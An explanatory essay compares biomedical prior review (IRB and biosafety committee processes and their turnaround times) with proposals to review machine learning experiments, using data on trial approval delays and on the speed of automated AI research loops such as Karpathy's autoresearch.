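# Why biomedical review burden estimates may mislead about reviewing machine learning experiments

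## What is prior review of research, and why is it proposed for AI experiments?

Prior review of research requires someone other than the researcher to approve work before it starts. Biomedical researchers in the United States get this approval mainly from committees at their own institutions. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects, and its counterpart in other countries is usually called a research ethics committee. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and often other biological hazards. Separate committees review animal research. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 11,913 registered IRBs and 1,362 registered IBCs as of September 2019.

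Machine learning has no general system of this kind. Jordan and others have proposed building one, with the biomedical committees as the model.

### What the two committees protect

IRBs arose in response to research that harmed its subjects. The Tuskegee syphilis study did the most to shape the American rules. Its researchers watched the disease progress in a marginalised group of men for 40 years, without outside evaluation or safeguards. The Belmont Report of the late 1970s set out the principles that such work had violated (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), and in 1991 federal agencies turned them into an enforceable regulation, the Common Rule.

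The current Common Rule, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires an IRB to have at least five members, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no other tie to the institution. Before the IRB approves a study, it must find that the study minimises risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the researchers will obtain informed consent and protect privacy where these apply. Nearly all of these criteria concern the people in the study. The rule also directs IRBs not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

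IBCs protect laboratory workers, neighbours and the environment from the material used in experiments, whereas IRBs protect the people whom researchers study. IBCs grew out of concerns in the mid-1970s, when biologists called a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments because nobody knew what the modified organisms might do outside the laboratory. Under the US National Institutes of Health guidelines (NIH, 2024), an IBC also has at least five members, who together must be able to judge the safety of recombinant work. At least two must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The committee checks what level of physical containment the work needs and whether the facilities, procedures and staff training are adequate.

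In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft policy that would replace the biosafety guidelines and extend the rules to biohazards in general. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### From protocol to approval, and afterwards

The process begins with a protocol, the written plan that a committee approves. For a study of human subjects, the protocol states the study's purpose, how the researchers will choose participants, what they will do with them, how they will ask for consent, and what will happen to the data. The amount of scrutiny depends on the plan's risk, and IRBs have three levels of review.

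- Exempt research falls outside most of the Common Rule's requirements. Examples are surveys with anonymous answers, harmless tasks such as having consenting adults play an online game, and analysis of publicly available data. A few exempt categories still need a limited IRB check on privacy.
- Expedited review needs no meeting. The chair, or one or more experienced members, can approve the study or ask for changes, though only the full committee can reject it. This route is open to listed kinds of research with minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination. "Expedited" describes the procedure and guarantees no particular speed.
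- Full board review takes place at a convened meeting. A majority of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. The study therefore waits for a meeting date, however little time the members need to read it.

An IBC follows a similar process. According to the University of Alabama's *Project Registration* page, the committee decides whether the rules apply, assigns a risk group and a containment level, approves, modifies or disapproves the project, and then monitors it. IBCs have less freedom than IRBs to let one person make the decision. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) says that the current guidelines forbid review by a single member and that the new policy would allow it for certain lower-risk work. However, the current guidelines already let researchers begin some low-risk experiments as soon as they notify the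 committee, which reviews the work afterward.

Approval covers only the plan as written. A researcher who wants to change the plan submits an amendment, and under the Common Rule must wait for approval before making the change unless it removes an immediate hazard to a subject. Minor changes can receive expedited review. Biosafety committees also treat minor and major changes differently. The University of Montana's *Research and Activity Requiring Review and Approval from the IBC* says that the biosafety officer or the chair can often approve a new staff member or a new cell line from an organism already on the protocol, while a new biological agent or a change of containment level goes to the full committee. Drexel University's *Submitting Changes to a Biosafety Protocol* describes a full-committee process in which a subcommittee first reads the amendment, the investigator revises it in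 response, and the revised version goes to the next meeting.

Committees also review research already under way, which is called continuing review. An IRB must re-examine full-board research at least once a year, but it need not do so for expedited studies or studies that have reached data analysis. NIH's draft biosafety policy would limit an IBC approval to three years, after which the researcher would file a new submission.

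The committee approves a protocol, which can cover many experiments. This matters little for a clinical trial, which is more or less one experiment, but it matters a lot in a laboratory. Ohio State University's *Biosafety Protocols and Amendments* tells researchers which additions require an amendment (a new strain of animal for the same work, a different tissue from an approved type of source, most new genes of interest) and which require a new protocol, such as adding virus work to a project that had none. Neither list includes repeating an approved procedure or trying it at another temperature, which laboratories do all the time. Researchers mostly return to the committee when their materials or hazards change.

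That latitude has limits. At Ohio State, even adding a fluorescent protein to approved recombinant work requires an amendment, and an amendment with significant changes goes through the same review as a new protocol and takes as long. Still, studies of review time report the time per protocol or per amendment, so anyone who wants to convert those figures into time per experiment also needs to know how many experiments each approval covered.

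### What counts as a machine learning experiment

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training is the process of tuning those numbers on data. Researchers use the word "experiment" for almost anything they run in order to learn how a model or a training method behaves. The main kinds differ a great deal in size:

- A small training run trains a model well below the scale of the leading systems, usually to see whether an idea works at all.
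- In a comparison of settings, the researcher trains the same model several times with one thing changed, such as the size of each tuning step, and looks at which version does best. Software often launches these runs in batches.
- An evaluation involves no training. The researcher gives a finished model a set of questions or tasks and scores the results.
- A frontier training run is a long, costly run that trains one of a developer's most capable models.

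Researchers run small experiments constantly and use the results of each to choose the next, while frontier runs are few and developers plan them well ahead.

Most of this work never reaches an IRB, mainly because of how a human subject is defined. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with that person, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that IRBs such as the one at Stanford, their own university, see no human subject when the research is about an algorithm and not human behaviour, and conclude that most AI research falls outside IRB purview.

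One objection is that models learn from data about people. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on human research protections, addresses this point and is less willing than Stanford's IRB to settle it by definition. SACHRP thought the regulation was never meant to treat a photograph of a face scraped from a website as not "about" the person in it merely because the researcher wants only to characterise faces in general. It also held that building a tool for use beyond the original dataset counts as research. But the practical result was much the same, because the exemption for reusing public or de-identified data covers much AI research. The remaining studies would probably count as minimal risk and go to expedited review. SACHRP was uneasy about this, and judged that much AI research complies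 with the rules without necessarily protecting the people in the data. Its opinions are advice to the health department and do not bind IRBs.

The Common Rule covers research that involves human subjects and that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that trains a model with its own money and no human subjects meets neither condition.

The split is visible in papers written for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference whose authors fill in a checklist that includes a question on IRB approval. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) answers "NA", meaning that the work involved neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that language models give, answers "Yes" because a departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University approved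 the part of the study in which outside people rated material. In these papers the answer depended on whether the research involved human subjects, though two papers can't show how common each case is. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes IRBs as historically rare in computer science but becoming more established.

### The proposal to review AI experiments in advance

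People who want prior review for AI are mostly worried about harms that an IRB would not consider even if it reviewed the work. For example, a model that helps someone spread disinformation, or that its developers cannot control, may not injure any study participant. Bernstein and colleagues also argue that the ethics statements conferences can require with each paper come too late for reviewers to change much, because the researchers have already chosen their data, models and evaluation methods.

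Jordan, a scholar of public administration then at Virginia Tech, accepted the need for oversight and designed an AI research review committee to provide it. The committee would judge the risks that specific projects pose to human well-being, animals, the living environment and national security infrastructure, but not research methods or the value of AI research as a whole. It would have at least seven members, with expertise in AI design and programming and at least one person from outside the institution.

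For the structure, Jordan borrowed a little from IRBs and animal committees and most from the IBC. IBCs deal with the science that is most uncertain, in Jordan's view, and they sort it into explicit risk groups, where IRBs can reach very different demands for similar studies. Jordan therefore drew up four risk groups for AI. The lowest contains programs that pose no threat to human decision-making or welfare, such as a game that adjusts to its player. Autocorrect and diagnostic software for physicians sit in the second group, because people may lose skills by relying on them. The highest is for systems whose harm would be irreparable, with self-replicating superintelligence as the example. The group, together with the kind of study, then sets the level of review:

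| Review in Jordan's design | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Classroom demonstration on a system with no network connection |
| Notify the committee before starting | Reverse engineering an existing system, with uncertain results |
| Committee approval before starting | Early test of an algorithm that responds to signs of human stress, with no human interaction |
| Approval by the committee and by an IRB or animal committee, with federal advice | Pilot study of a self-correcting algorithm with healthy volunteers |
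| Committee review, with federal advice on containment | Release of a self-replicating system into a loosely controlled network |
| Committee and federal review | Deployment of a system without a reliable "kill switch" |

Most of these examples are deployments or tests around people, and everyday machine learning experiments are hard to classify. Someone comparing ten settings for a small language model would have to work out the risk group from what the finished system might do. Since a language model can both correct spelling and suggest diagnoses, it would seem to belong in the second group. Depending on the kind of study, that could mean approval before starting. It matters a great deal whether that approval would cover the whole project or only one batch of runs. Jordan's application form describes a "research project" and its duration, and the committee's staff would track amendments,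 so the design seems to keep the protocol as the unit of review. It has no rule for which changes to a training run would need an amendment.

Jordan concedes that rigid review can limit researchers' freedom and take time and money, but does not quantify these effects, and expects the adjustment to be uncomfortable. Biomedical research continues under prior review, which might suggest that AI research could too, though Jordan does not put it so bluntly. This inference assumes that review burdens AI researchers about as much as biomedical ones. Even if both wait a similar number of weeks for approval, the burden also depends on how long the work itself takes and how much of it can go ahead on one approval.

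## How long does biomedical review take, and how much of a project is that?

Most published estimates of biomedical review count the calendar days from when a researcher submits a protocol to when the committee approves it. For a new study that needs full board IRB review, the median is usually between three weeks and three months, depending on the institution. Expedited review is generally faster, though at a slow institution it can take longer than full board review at a fast one. Public figures for biosafety committees are scarcer, but at Indiana University new biosafety protocols took about eight weeks.

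These turnaround times are easy to confuse with review delay and review effort. Review delay is the calendar time during which work waits for approval, and it can be much shorter than the turnaround if the researchers still have contracts to sign or staff to hire. Review effort is the working hours that researchers and reviewers spend on review, whether or not any work is held up. Review offices routinely report turnaround but rarely report delay or effort, which matter more for estimating the burden of review.

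### IRB turnaround times

*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017), one of the largest comparisons, covered 807 trials of drugs and medical devices at five University of California campuses. It measured how long each trial spent in the IRB's office before reaching a committee, how long the committee then took, and the total. Trials that ran at several sites had a median total of 63 days, and the middle half took between 40 and 96 days.

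Much of the variation came from reviews that a trial needed in addition to the IRB's, such as biosafety review, scientific review, and an analysis of which treatment costs an insurer would cover. At three of the campuses, only 15% of trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and the median time to IRB approval was 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials needed three or more, and the median was 85 days. All five campuses belong to one university system and share its policies, so Caligiuri and colleagues suspect that the two groups of campuses interpreted the policies differently. Speed also varied by committee, and three of the 15 had a median committee time of 57 days, twice that of the other 12.

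The sample leaves out the slowest cases, because it includes only trials that the IRB both received and approved during 2014. This rule may explain part of the fall in the median from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 days in the third, which the paper presents as a benefit of regular feedback to the IRB offices. The quarters probably go by submission date, since trials both received and approved within the first three months of the year could hardly have a median of 103 days. If so, a trial submitted in January had almost a year to gain approval and enter the sample, while one submitted at the end of September had three months, and the median would have fallen somewhat even if reviews had not become faster.

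Some institutions publish their own review times. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives medians for each quarter, most recently the third quarter of 2026. Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* (2025) covers a full year at a large New York medical school, and Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) covers three quarters. AAHRPP (2022), which accredits research protection programmes, collected times from its accredited academic organisations, nearly all of them American. Outside the United States, *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* covers 150 cases of a trial opening at a site, 126 of them in Australia.

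| Source | Period | Full board or trial, median days | Expedited, median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caligiuri and colleagues, two groups of campuses | 2014 | 58 and 85 | – |
| AAHRPP | 2021 | 43.5 | 22 |
| Indiana University, range of quarterly medians | July 2024 to March 2025 | 14 to 39 | 17 to 22.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 2025 | 73 | 45 |
| Boston University | July to September 2026 | 22 | 5 |
| *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals* | – | 48 | – |

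By total time, Boston is more than three times as fast as Mount Sinai for full board review and nine times as fast for expedited review. Part of the gap comes from time outside the IRB's office. Both totals include days when a submission is back with the researchers, but Mount Sinai's also includes time with sponsors and other reviewing committees. Counting only days in the IRB's office, the full board medians are 21 days at Boston and 40 at Mount Sinai. That is still a large difference, but Boston's median comes from nine studies in one quarter, and medians can shift between quarters even with more studies. Indiana's IRB handled more than 40 full board studies a quarter, and its median rose from 14 days to 39, then fell to 23.

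AAHRPP measures review time from a "complete" submission, so time that a researcher spends fixing an incomplete application may not count. The median full board study reached its meeting 14 days after a complete submission, whereas approval took 43.5 days. Most of the time therefore came after the committee first discussed the study, when researchers typically answer questions and revise.

A median also doesn't show the slow cases, which are the ones researchers remember. At Boston, a quarter of full board studies took longer than 41 days, and the slowest took 109. One expedited study took 108 days, although the median was 5. A researcher who has to promise a start date to a funder or a new employee would plan around the slow cases.

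### Biosafety committees

Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2022) gives approval times for the biosafety committee on its Bloomington campus. In the four quarters from July 2021 to June 2022, the median time to approve a new protocol that needed the full committee was 57, 53.5, 53 and 59 days. These medians vary less than the IRB's, which is a little surprising because the committee completed only 24 such protocols in the whole year and three in the last quarter.

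The committee first reviewed these protocols after a median of 23 to 34 days, including a preliminary check by staff, and approval took roughly that long again. Meeting every day would therefore have removed only part of the wait, because the researchers would still have had to make revisions.

The University of California data give a rough idea of how long IRB approval takes when a study also needs biosafety review. Caligiuri and colleagues found a median of 81 days for such trials. The biosafety committee is unlikely to account for the whole difference from other trials, because a trial that gives people genetically modified material probably raises harder questions for the IRB as well.

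Both committees can move much faster when they prioritize a study. In late March 2020, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital needed permission to collect samples from children with COVID-19 and to handle them at a stricter level of containment. According to *Establishment of a pediatric COVID-19 biorepository*, the biosafety committee approved the work within two weeks and the IRB in two days, because both were prioritizing COVID-19 research. This suggests that the reading and deliberation take days and that much of an ordinary turnaround is queueing and correspondence, though a committee can't prioritize every study.

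### What turnaround times leave out

Review time is counted from submission, and by then the researchers may have been preparing for months. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study of quality improvement in health care through 14 IRBs. The lead researchers at the sites took 45 days on average to submit it, and the IRBs then took 14 days to approve it. A turnaround report would show only the 14 days. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes a similar pattern in a network of genomic medicine projects. The sites spent a median of 60 days preparing their first submission, then waited a median of 32 business days, or about six and a half weeks, for approval. The site with the fastest approval had already spent several years discussing its plans with people including the IRB's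 leadership.

Review accounts for only part of this preparation time. A research team has to decide how to choose participants and store data whether or not a committee asks, and some of the 60 days went into developing the protocol itself. Review adds the time spent on tasks such as filling in forms and guessing what the committee will want. None of these studies separates this added time from the rest.

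Review effort is even less well documented. *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies* (Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ethics approval for one study of existing patient records at Hannover Medical School in Germany takes 8.5 to 18.5 hours of work, with 4 to 10 hours for the applicants and 4.5 to 8.5 for the committee. The researchers got these estimates by describing the forms to two chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini, rather than by timing anyone. The paper's findings about the forms themselves are more reliable because they come from a mock application created in the hospital's system. It required eight documents and about 17 pages, and the applicant had to repeat information from elsewhere in the application 32 times.

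The AAHRPP data allow a rough check on how much time reviewers spend. The median academic organisation had one IRB staff member for every 181 active studies. If a staff member works about 1,800 hours a year, each active study gets around ten hours of staff time annually. This includes amendments and continuing review as well as new applications, but excludes the time of committee members, many of whom are faculty with other jobs. Even so, it is the same order of magnitude as the chatbots' answer. Reviewing a study seems to take a few working days of work at most, whether approval takes a week or three months.

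Review also changes the research, and turnaround times don't show whether a change was worth making. A committee that spends an extra month correcting a dangerous dose has done its job. Caligiuri and colleagues acknowledge that some protocols need revision and that delay can then be entirely appropriate. But a researcher may also drop a useful part of a study because it would be hard to get approved, or never propose the study at all, and turnaround reports don't include studies that nobody submitted.

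Silberman and Kahn (2011) tried to review all of these costs together in *The Milbank Quarterly*, a health policy journal. They searched for every study with primary data on the costs of IRB review and found 52. They counted time, money and restrictions on the scope of research as costs, but called a cost burdensome only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. They found burden by that standard. Waiting for approval had delayed the start of some projects, IRBs that received identical protocols had asked for different and even competing revisions, and some IRB decisions did not agree with federal guidance.

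They also concluded that the evidence was too limited to give a valid estimate of the burden or a basis for reforming IRBs. The one exception was research at several sites, where they thought repeated local reviews were likely to be burdensome. Burden is hard to measure partly because, under their definition, a researcher has to know both how long a review took and which parts of it protected nobody, and the office's records contain only the dates.

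Later writers have not always been this cautious. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose which IRB reviews their work, cites a review of 52 studies, evidently Silberman and Kahn's, for the finding that IRBs vary widely. It then calls the burden on research "substantial". The review supports the claim about variation, but it doesn't establish the size of the burden. Neither do the turnaround figures published since 2011, because they still measure only the time between two dates.

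### Approval as a share of a long project

For a clinical trial, even a slow approval is usually a small part of the project's length. In *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)*, Tice, Carroll and colleagues (2013) analysed 848 studies that closed at Northwestern University in 2010 and 2011. Approval took a mean of 60 days for new studies that went to a full panel. Studies that enrolled at least one person stayed open for a mean of 42.9 months after approval. If review takes two months and the research then takes about 43, review is a little over 4% of the total.

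The paper's wording is not entirely clear on whether the 60 days covers all the studies or only the 144 that closed without enrolling anyone. Those 144 stayed open for a mean of 20.8 months, so review would be about 9% of their total time. Either way, the premise holds for projects of this length. It also holds for slower committees. Mount Sinai's median of 73 days is about 6% of the total for a study that then runs for three years.

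Even if review takes up a small share of a project's time, it can still do a lot of damage when the project has a deadline. Among the 144 Northwestern studies with no participants, 41 failed because of recruitment problems, and in most of those cases the sponsor had already found enough participants at other sites. Tice and colleagues don't say how much of the lost time was due to the IRB, but a site that misses the enrolment window by a week loses the whole study.

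The share also depends on whether the rest of the project was waiting on the IRB. Dilts and Sandler (2006), in *Invisible Barriers to Clinical Trials*, mapped the more than 110 steps needed to open a cancer trial at the Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center in Tennessee and timed them from past records. The median trial took 171 days to open. The IRB took a median of 47 days, less than the committee that judged scientific merit (70) or contracts and grants (78.5). According to Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials*, Dilts had no particular expectation, but nearly everyone had told him that the IRB would be the main cause of delay.

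The three medians add up to 195.5 days, which is more than the 171 days for the whole process. This suggests that the steps overlapped but doesn't prove it, because medians need not add up. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a later case and gives stronger evidence of overlap, because it reports means, which do add up. It followed one trial at four American children's hospitals, where the time from first contact to first participant averaged 64 weeks. Budget negotiations averaged 36 weeks and negotiations over the trial agreement averaged 41, for a total of 77, so the two must have overlapped by at least 13 weeks on average.

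When steps overlap, the delay that an IRB causes is not the same as the time it takes. Suppose the IRB approves a trial on day *A*, and everything else the trial needs is ready on day *B*. The delay due to the IRB is then

*delay* = max(0, *A* − *B*).

The Vanderbilt medians can illustrate this, if we ignore all the other steps. Suppose that scientific review takes 70 days, the IRB then takes 47 days, and the lawyers start on the contract on day 0 and take 78.5 days. Scientific review and the contract are both done by day 78.5, but the IRB finishes on day 117, so it delays the trial by 38.5 days. If the lawyers instead wait for scientific review to finish, the same 47-day IRB review causes no delay, because the contract isn't ready until day 148.5, more than a month after IRB approval.

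The first half of this order is realistic. *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies* describes scientific review at academic medical centres as an initial filter before the IRB. The start of contract work varies more. Tice and colleagues cite an estimate that submitting a trial to the IRB and the contracts office at different times adds more than 30 days to approval, or about 20%. Researchers could save that time by submitting to both at once, even if no committee worked faster.

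Dilts says in the Relias Media article that an organisation that halves its IRB time should not expect to open studies twice as fast. He thinks researchers blame the IRB anyway because they see much more of its review than of the contract negotiation. They have to answer the IRB's comments themselves, while someone else negotiates the contract. Dilts also finds waste in IRB processes. By his team's count, less than a third of the steps in Vanderbilt's process added anything to the final protocol. At another organisation, he says, staff might spend a day making 25 paper copies of each protocol.

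Norman Goldfarb, who edited a journal on clinical research practice, disagreed in the same article. He cited one month of 2007 data from the research company Quintiles. At sites that used their own local IRB, contracts took 121 days and the regulatory process took 157. At sites that used a central IRB, they took 28 and 44 days. The regulatory process took longer than contracts in both groups, the reverse of what Dilts found at Vanderbilt.

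Contracts were also four times faster at the central-IRB sites, even though an IRB does not negotiate contracts. Those sites may have been better organised, or, as Goldfarb suggests, people may adjust to the slowest step. If a site has just missed an IRB meeting and the next is four weeks away, nobody hurries the contract, and if the contract will take months, nobody hurries the IRB application. In that case the formula above would understate the delay a slow IRB causes, because expecting a late day *A* would have made day *B* later too. Neither dataset can distinguish between these explanations.

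### Do IRBs delay trials? Pearce and Tsan

The same difficulty underlies a 2026 dispute. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) argues that ethics review leads to deaths, because a patient with a fatal disease may die while a committee of people who don't have the disease decides whether an experimental treatment is too risky to test. Pearce also argues that the system gives too much weight to injuries caused by trials, because people notice those injuries but rarely notice when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Pearce wants terminally ill patients to decide for themselves whether to join a trial, with the IRB making sure that they have good information.

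The asymmetry Pearce describes is real, and his argument doesn't depend on an exact number of days. However, most of the evidence he gives for deaths concerns delays in approving drugs for sale after testing, whereas an IRB decides whether a test can begin. He cites work on the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove that a drug works before selling it, on drugs that reached Europe years before the United States, and on a median lag of 1,004 days between American and Chinese approval of drugs for rare diseases.

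His main example of faster work is the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, which he says succeeded by running in parallel steps that are normally done in sequence. This is an argument for rearranging the process, and Dilts might well accept it.

Tsan objected in a commentary that there was "no evidence" that IRB review delays clinical trials, as quoted in Pearce's *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026). Pearce replies that he had cited several peer-reviewed articles showing such delays, and that Tsan had confused "no data I accept" with "no data exists". Pearce also thinks Tsan contradicts himself by later conceding that the system "might have caused some delay" in the past.

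The claim that there is no evidence is too strong if taken literally, because Silberman and Kahn had already found cases in which waiting for an IRB delayed the start of a project. It is more defensible to say that a long turnaround is not evidence of an equally long delay. The Vanderbilt data support this, and the same objection applies to two figures in Pearce's reply. The first is a median of 216 days from the first call about a study to approval by a central IRB, which includes whatever the sites did before they submitted anything. The second is a median of 784 days from the first submission to a regulatory authority until a site opened for a stroke trial. Ethics review probably did not account for most of those two years, since the interval can also include regulatory review, contracts, staff training and supplies.

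Pearce seems right that IRBs delay some trials, but there is no good estimate of how many or by how much. Making one would require recording, for a large sample of trials, the day when everything except IRB approval was ready. None of the turnaround reports does this. Estimating deaths from delay also requires assuming that the treatment works, which nobody knows when the IRB is deciding. Such an estimate is possible for a particular trial with hindsight. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that delay to ISIS-2, a landmark trial of heart attack treatments, led to several thousand deaths. But ISIS-2 tested treatments that turned out to save many lives. The same delay to a trial of a useless drug would have done patients no harm, or even spared some of them side effects.

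### Short, low-risk studies

The claim that review is a small share of a project holds only for long projects, and many biomedical studies are short. A doctor who wants to know how often a complication followed a certain operation may need only a month with existing patient records. If approval takes 45 days, the median for expedited review at Mount Sinai, it makes up 60% of the total time. With Boston University's median of 5 days, it would make up 14%. Some such studies qualify as exempt, but the researcher generally still has to wait for the review office to confirm that.

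Lower risk shortens review, but by less than it shortens the work. At Northwestern, expedited studies took a mean of 51 days to approve, compared with 60 for studies that went to a full panel. Among the AAHRPP organisations, expedited review took about half as long as full board review. A records study can easily take a thirtieth as long as a three-year trial, so review takes up a far larger share of the project even when it is twice as fast.

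Research during an outbreak also has results that go out of date. *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* looks back at 16 studies from the COVID-19 pandemic that were meant to give governments quick answers to practical questions. Approvals took a median of 77 days. Ethics review was by far the slowest part, with a median of 50 days, the opposite of the pattern at Vanderbilt. Twelve of the teams used an expedited route, but it did not shorten their reviews. Among other things, the teams blamed the frequency of meetings and reviewers' unfamiliarity with this kind of research. Some committees had asked them to adapt their studies to clinical trial requirements. The other approvals took a median of 20 days, so the ethics review had little else to overlap with, and most of its turnaround was probably delay.

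The most extreme case comes from interviews by the Institute for Progress. Approval of a rare-disease study that used only samples already in a biobank took two and a half years. The university discouraged the researchers from writing their own application and made them work through a writer it employed. The first draft took six months and was followed by rounds of contradictory edits. When the institute later described the study to an independent IRB, the IRB said that it would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the review would have cost $1,105 and taken about seven days. This is one anonymous account, chosen by an organisation that wants to change the system, and it doesn't show how common such cases are. It does show that a turnaround figure can badly understate the burden on a simple study, because a figure measured from submission would leave out the six months before there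 was an application to submit.

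## How fast do machine learning experiments run?

A study of existing patient records may take only a month, but many machine learning experiments are much shorter. In autoresearch, a program that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes.

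### One experiment cycle

An experiment cycle is the time from starting one experiment to being ready to start the next that depends on it. In autoresearch, as VentureBeat describes it, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It reads the training code and forms an idea for a change, such as a different learning rate (the size of each tuning step) or a different number of layers in the model.
2. It edits the code.
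3. It trains a model with the edited code for five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training.
4. It reads the model's score on text that was not in the training data. The score is in bits per byte, which is how many bits the model would need to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better.
5. It keeps the edit if the score improved, and otherwise restores the old code.

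The last step is a strict rule. In the notation of *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which gave teams of agents the same kind of task, *P*ₜ₋₁ is the code before experiment *t*, Δ*P*ₜ is the edit, and *L* is the score. The agent keeps the edit if and only if

*L*(*P*ₜ₋₁ + Δ*P*ₜ) < *L*(*P*ₜ₋₁).

Human researchers work through much the same loop, but they take longer between runs because they have to think, write code and sleep.

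Five-minute runs allow at most 12 full experiments an hour. In one overnight session Karpathy's agent completed 126, which lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. He then left the agent to work on a 12-layer model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped. Those 20 also worked on larger models, where together they cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is an 11% gain on code that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned. (700 full runs would take 58 hours, so either "two days" is rounded down or some runs crashed early.)

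*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate from its own runs of the task. Its best code-editing agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made about 302 attempts in 24 hours of training, or nearly 13 an hour. The rate exceeded 12 an hour because some attempts ran out of memory and stopped within 30 seconds. The 24 hours exclude the time the agent spent thinking between runs, so the rate per hour of elapsed time would be lower.

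Fast cycles don't require AI agents either. Ferreira and colleagues also tested conventional tuning software, which adjusts only a fixed list of numerical settings. Its results were about as good as those of a code-editing agent with a smaller language model, and it reached them roughly four times faster.

A user on autoresearch's discussion page worried that so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the text used for scoring. If an agent tries 700 changes against the same text, some will look like improvements only by luck or because they suit that particular text. The best evidence against this worry is that the 20 changes Karpathy kept also helped larger models, which lucky changes mostly shouldn't do. Another user asked whether the overnight drop in the score was noticeable, and Karpathy replied that the gains were real and substantial.

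### Why the cycles cannot all run at once

With 700 GPUs, Karpathy could in principle have tried 700 changes in five minutes, but not the same 700, because the agent chose each change after seeing how the earlier ones had turned out. If the agent finds that a deeper model scores better, for example, it should settle the depth before it tunes the learning rate, because the best rate may differ between the deeper model and the old one. Two edits that each help alone may also fail to help together, and the agent can only find that out by testing one on top of the other.

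Ferreira and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this matters. Their methods included random search and TPE. Random search ignores earlier results, so someone with enough GPUs could run every attempt at once. TPE, a standard algorithm, uses earlier results to pick the next settings. Both had 24 hours of training time and started from a score of about 0.991. Random search lowered it to 0.9873 on average and TPE lowered it to 0.9768, so random search made only about a quarter of the improvement. Random search also ran out of memory in 56% of attempts, while TPE learned which settings to avoid and ran out in 11%.

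Earlier results don't help much if the method uses them badly. Some of the language models that chose settings from the same list were given the full history and still did no better than random search.

Some of the work can run in parallel. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents worked side by side, and each cycle produced about 25 candidates on average, many of them variations on one promising idea. A project like this therefore has many more experiments than cycles. Candidates in a batch don't need each other's results, but the choice of the next batch depends on those results.

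Agents can also work as a team if they share what they learn. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared autoresearch's single agent with a team whose members could all see every result, including the failures. The team needed 34 experiments to reach the score that the single agent reached after 65. Since this comparison counts experiments rather than hours, the team's advantage came from choosing better experiments and not just from running more at once.

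This dependence creates a problem for prior review that a faster committee would not solve. Karpathy could not have submitted a list of 700 changes for approval on the first day, because the agent had not yet thought of most of them. A committee would have had to approve each change as the agent proposed it, or approve something broader than a single experiment.

### The slow parts of the field

Some machine learning experiments iterate in hours, but frontier training runs take months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI model training, lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. A 90-day run takes as long as about 26,000 of Karpathy's experiments run back to back.

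Three months is an assumption for the frontier runs of late 2026, because Epoch AI's newest entry dates from July 2025. The true figure could well be higher. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 3, a frontier run would now take more than five months. But the four models above came out over nearly two years without getting any slower to train. Epoch AI also expects training time to stop growing once it reaches around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms.

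Many projects fall between five minutes and three months. *LLMZero* (2026) used agents to tune reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs after its main training. One agent could run only six to nine training rounds per task, which used 488 to 709 GPU-hours. That is about 80 GPU-hours a round, or ten hours if eight GPUs share the work, so a researcher could run a round overnight. The agent checked the measurements every 5 to 30 minutes and could stop a round early if training was going badly.

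Large evaluations can also be slow, but they are easier to speed up. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tested four research agents on 15 medical tasks, three times each, and allowed up to 12 hours per attempt. Running the 180 attempts one after another on a single machine could take 90 days. But the attempts are independent, so running them at the same time on 180 machines would take at most 12 hours.

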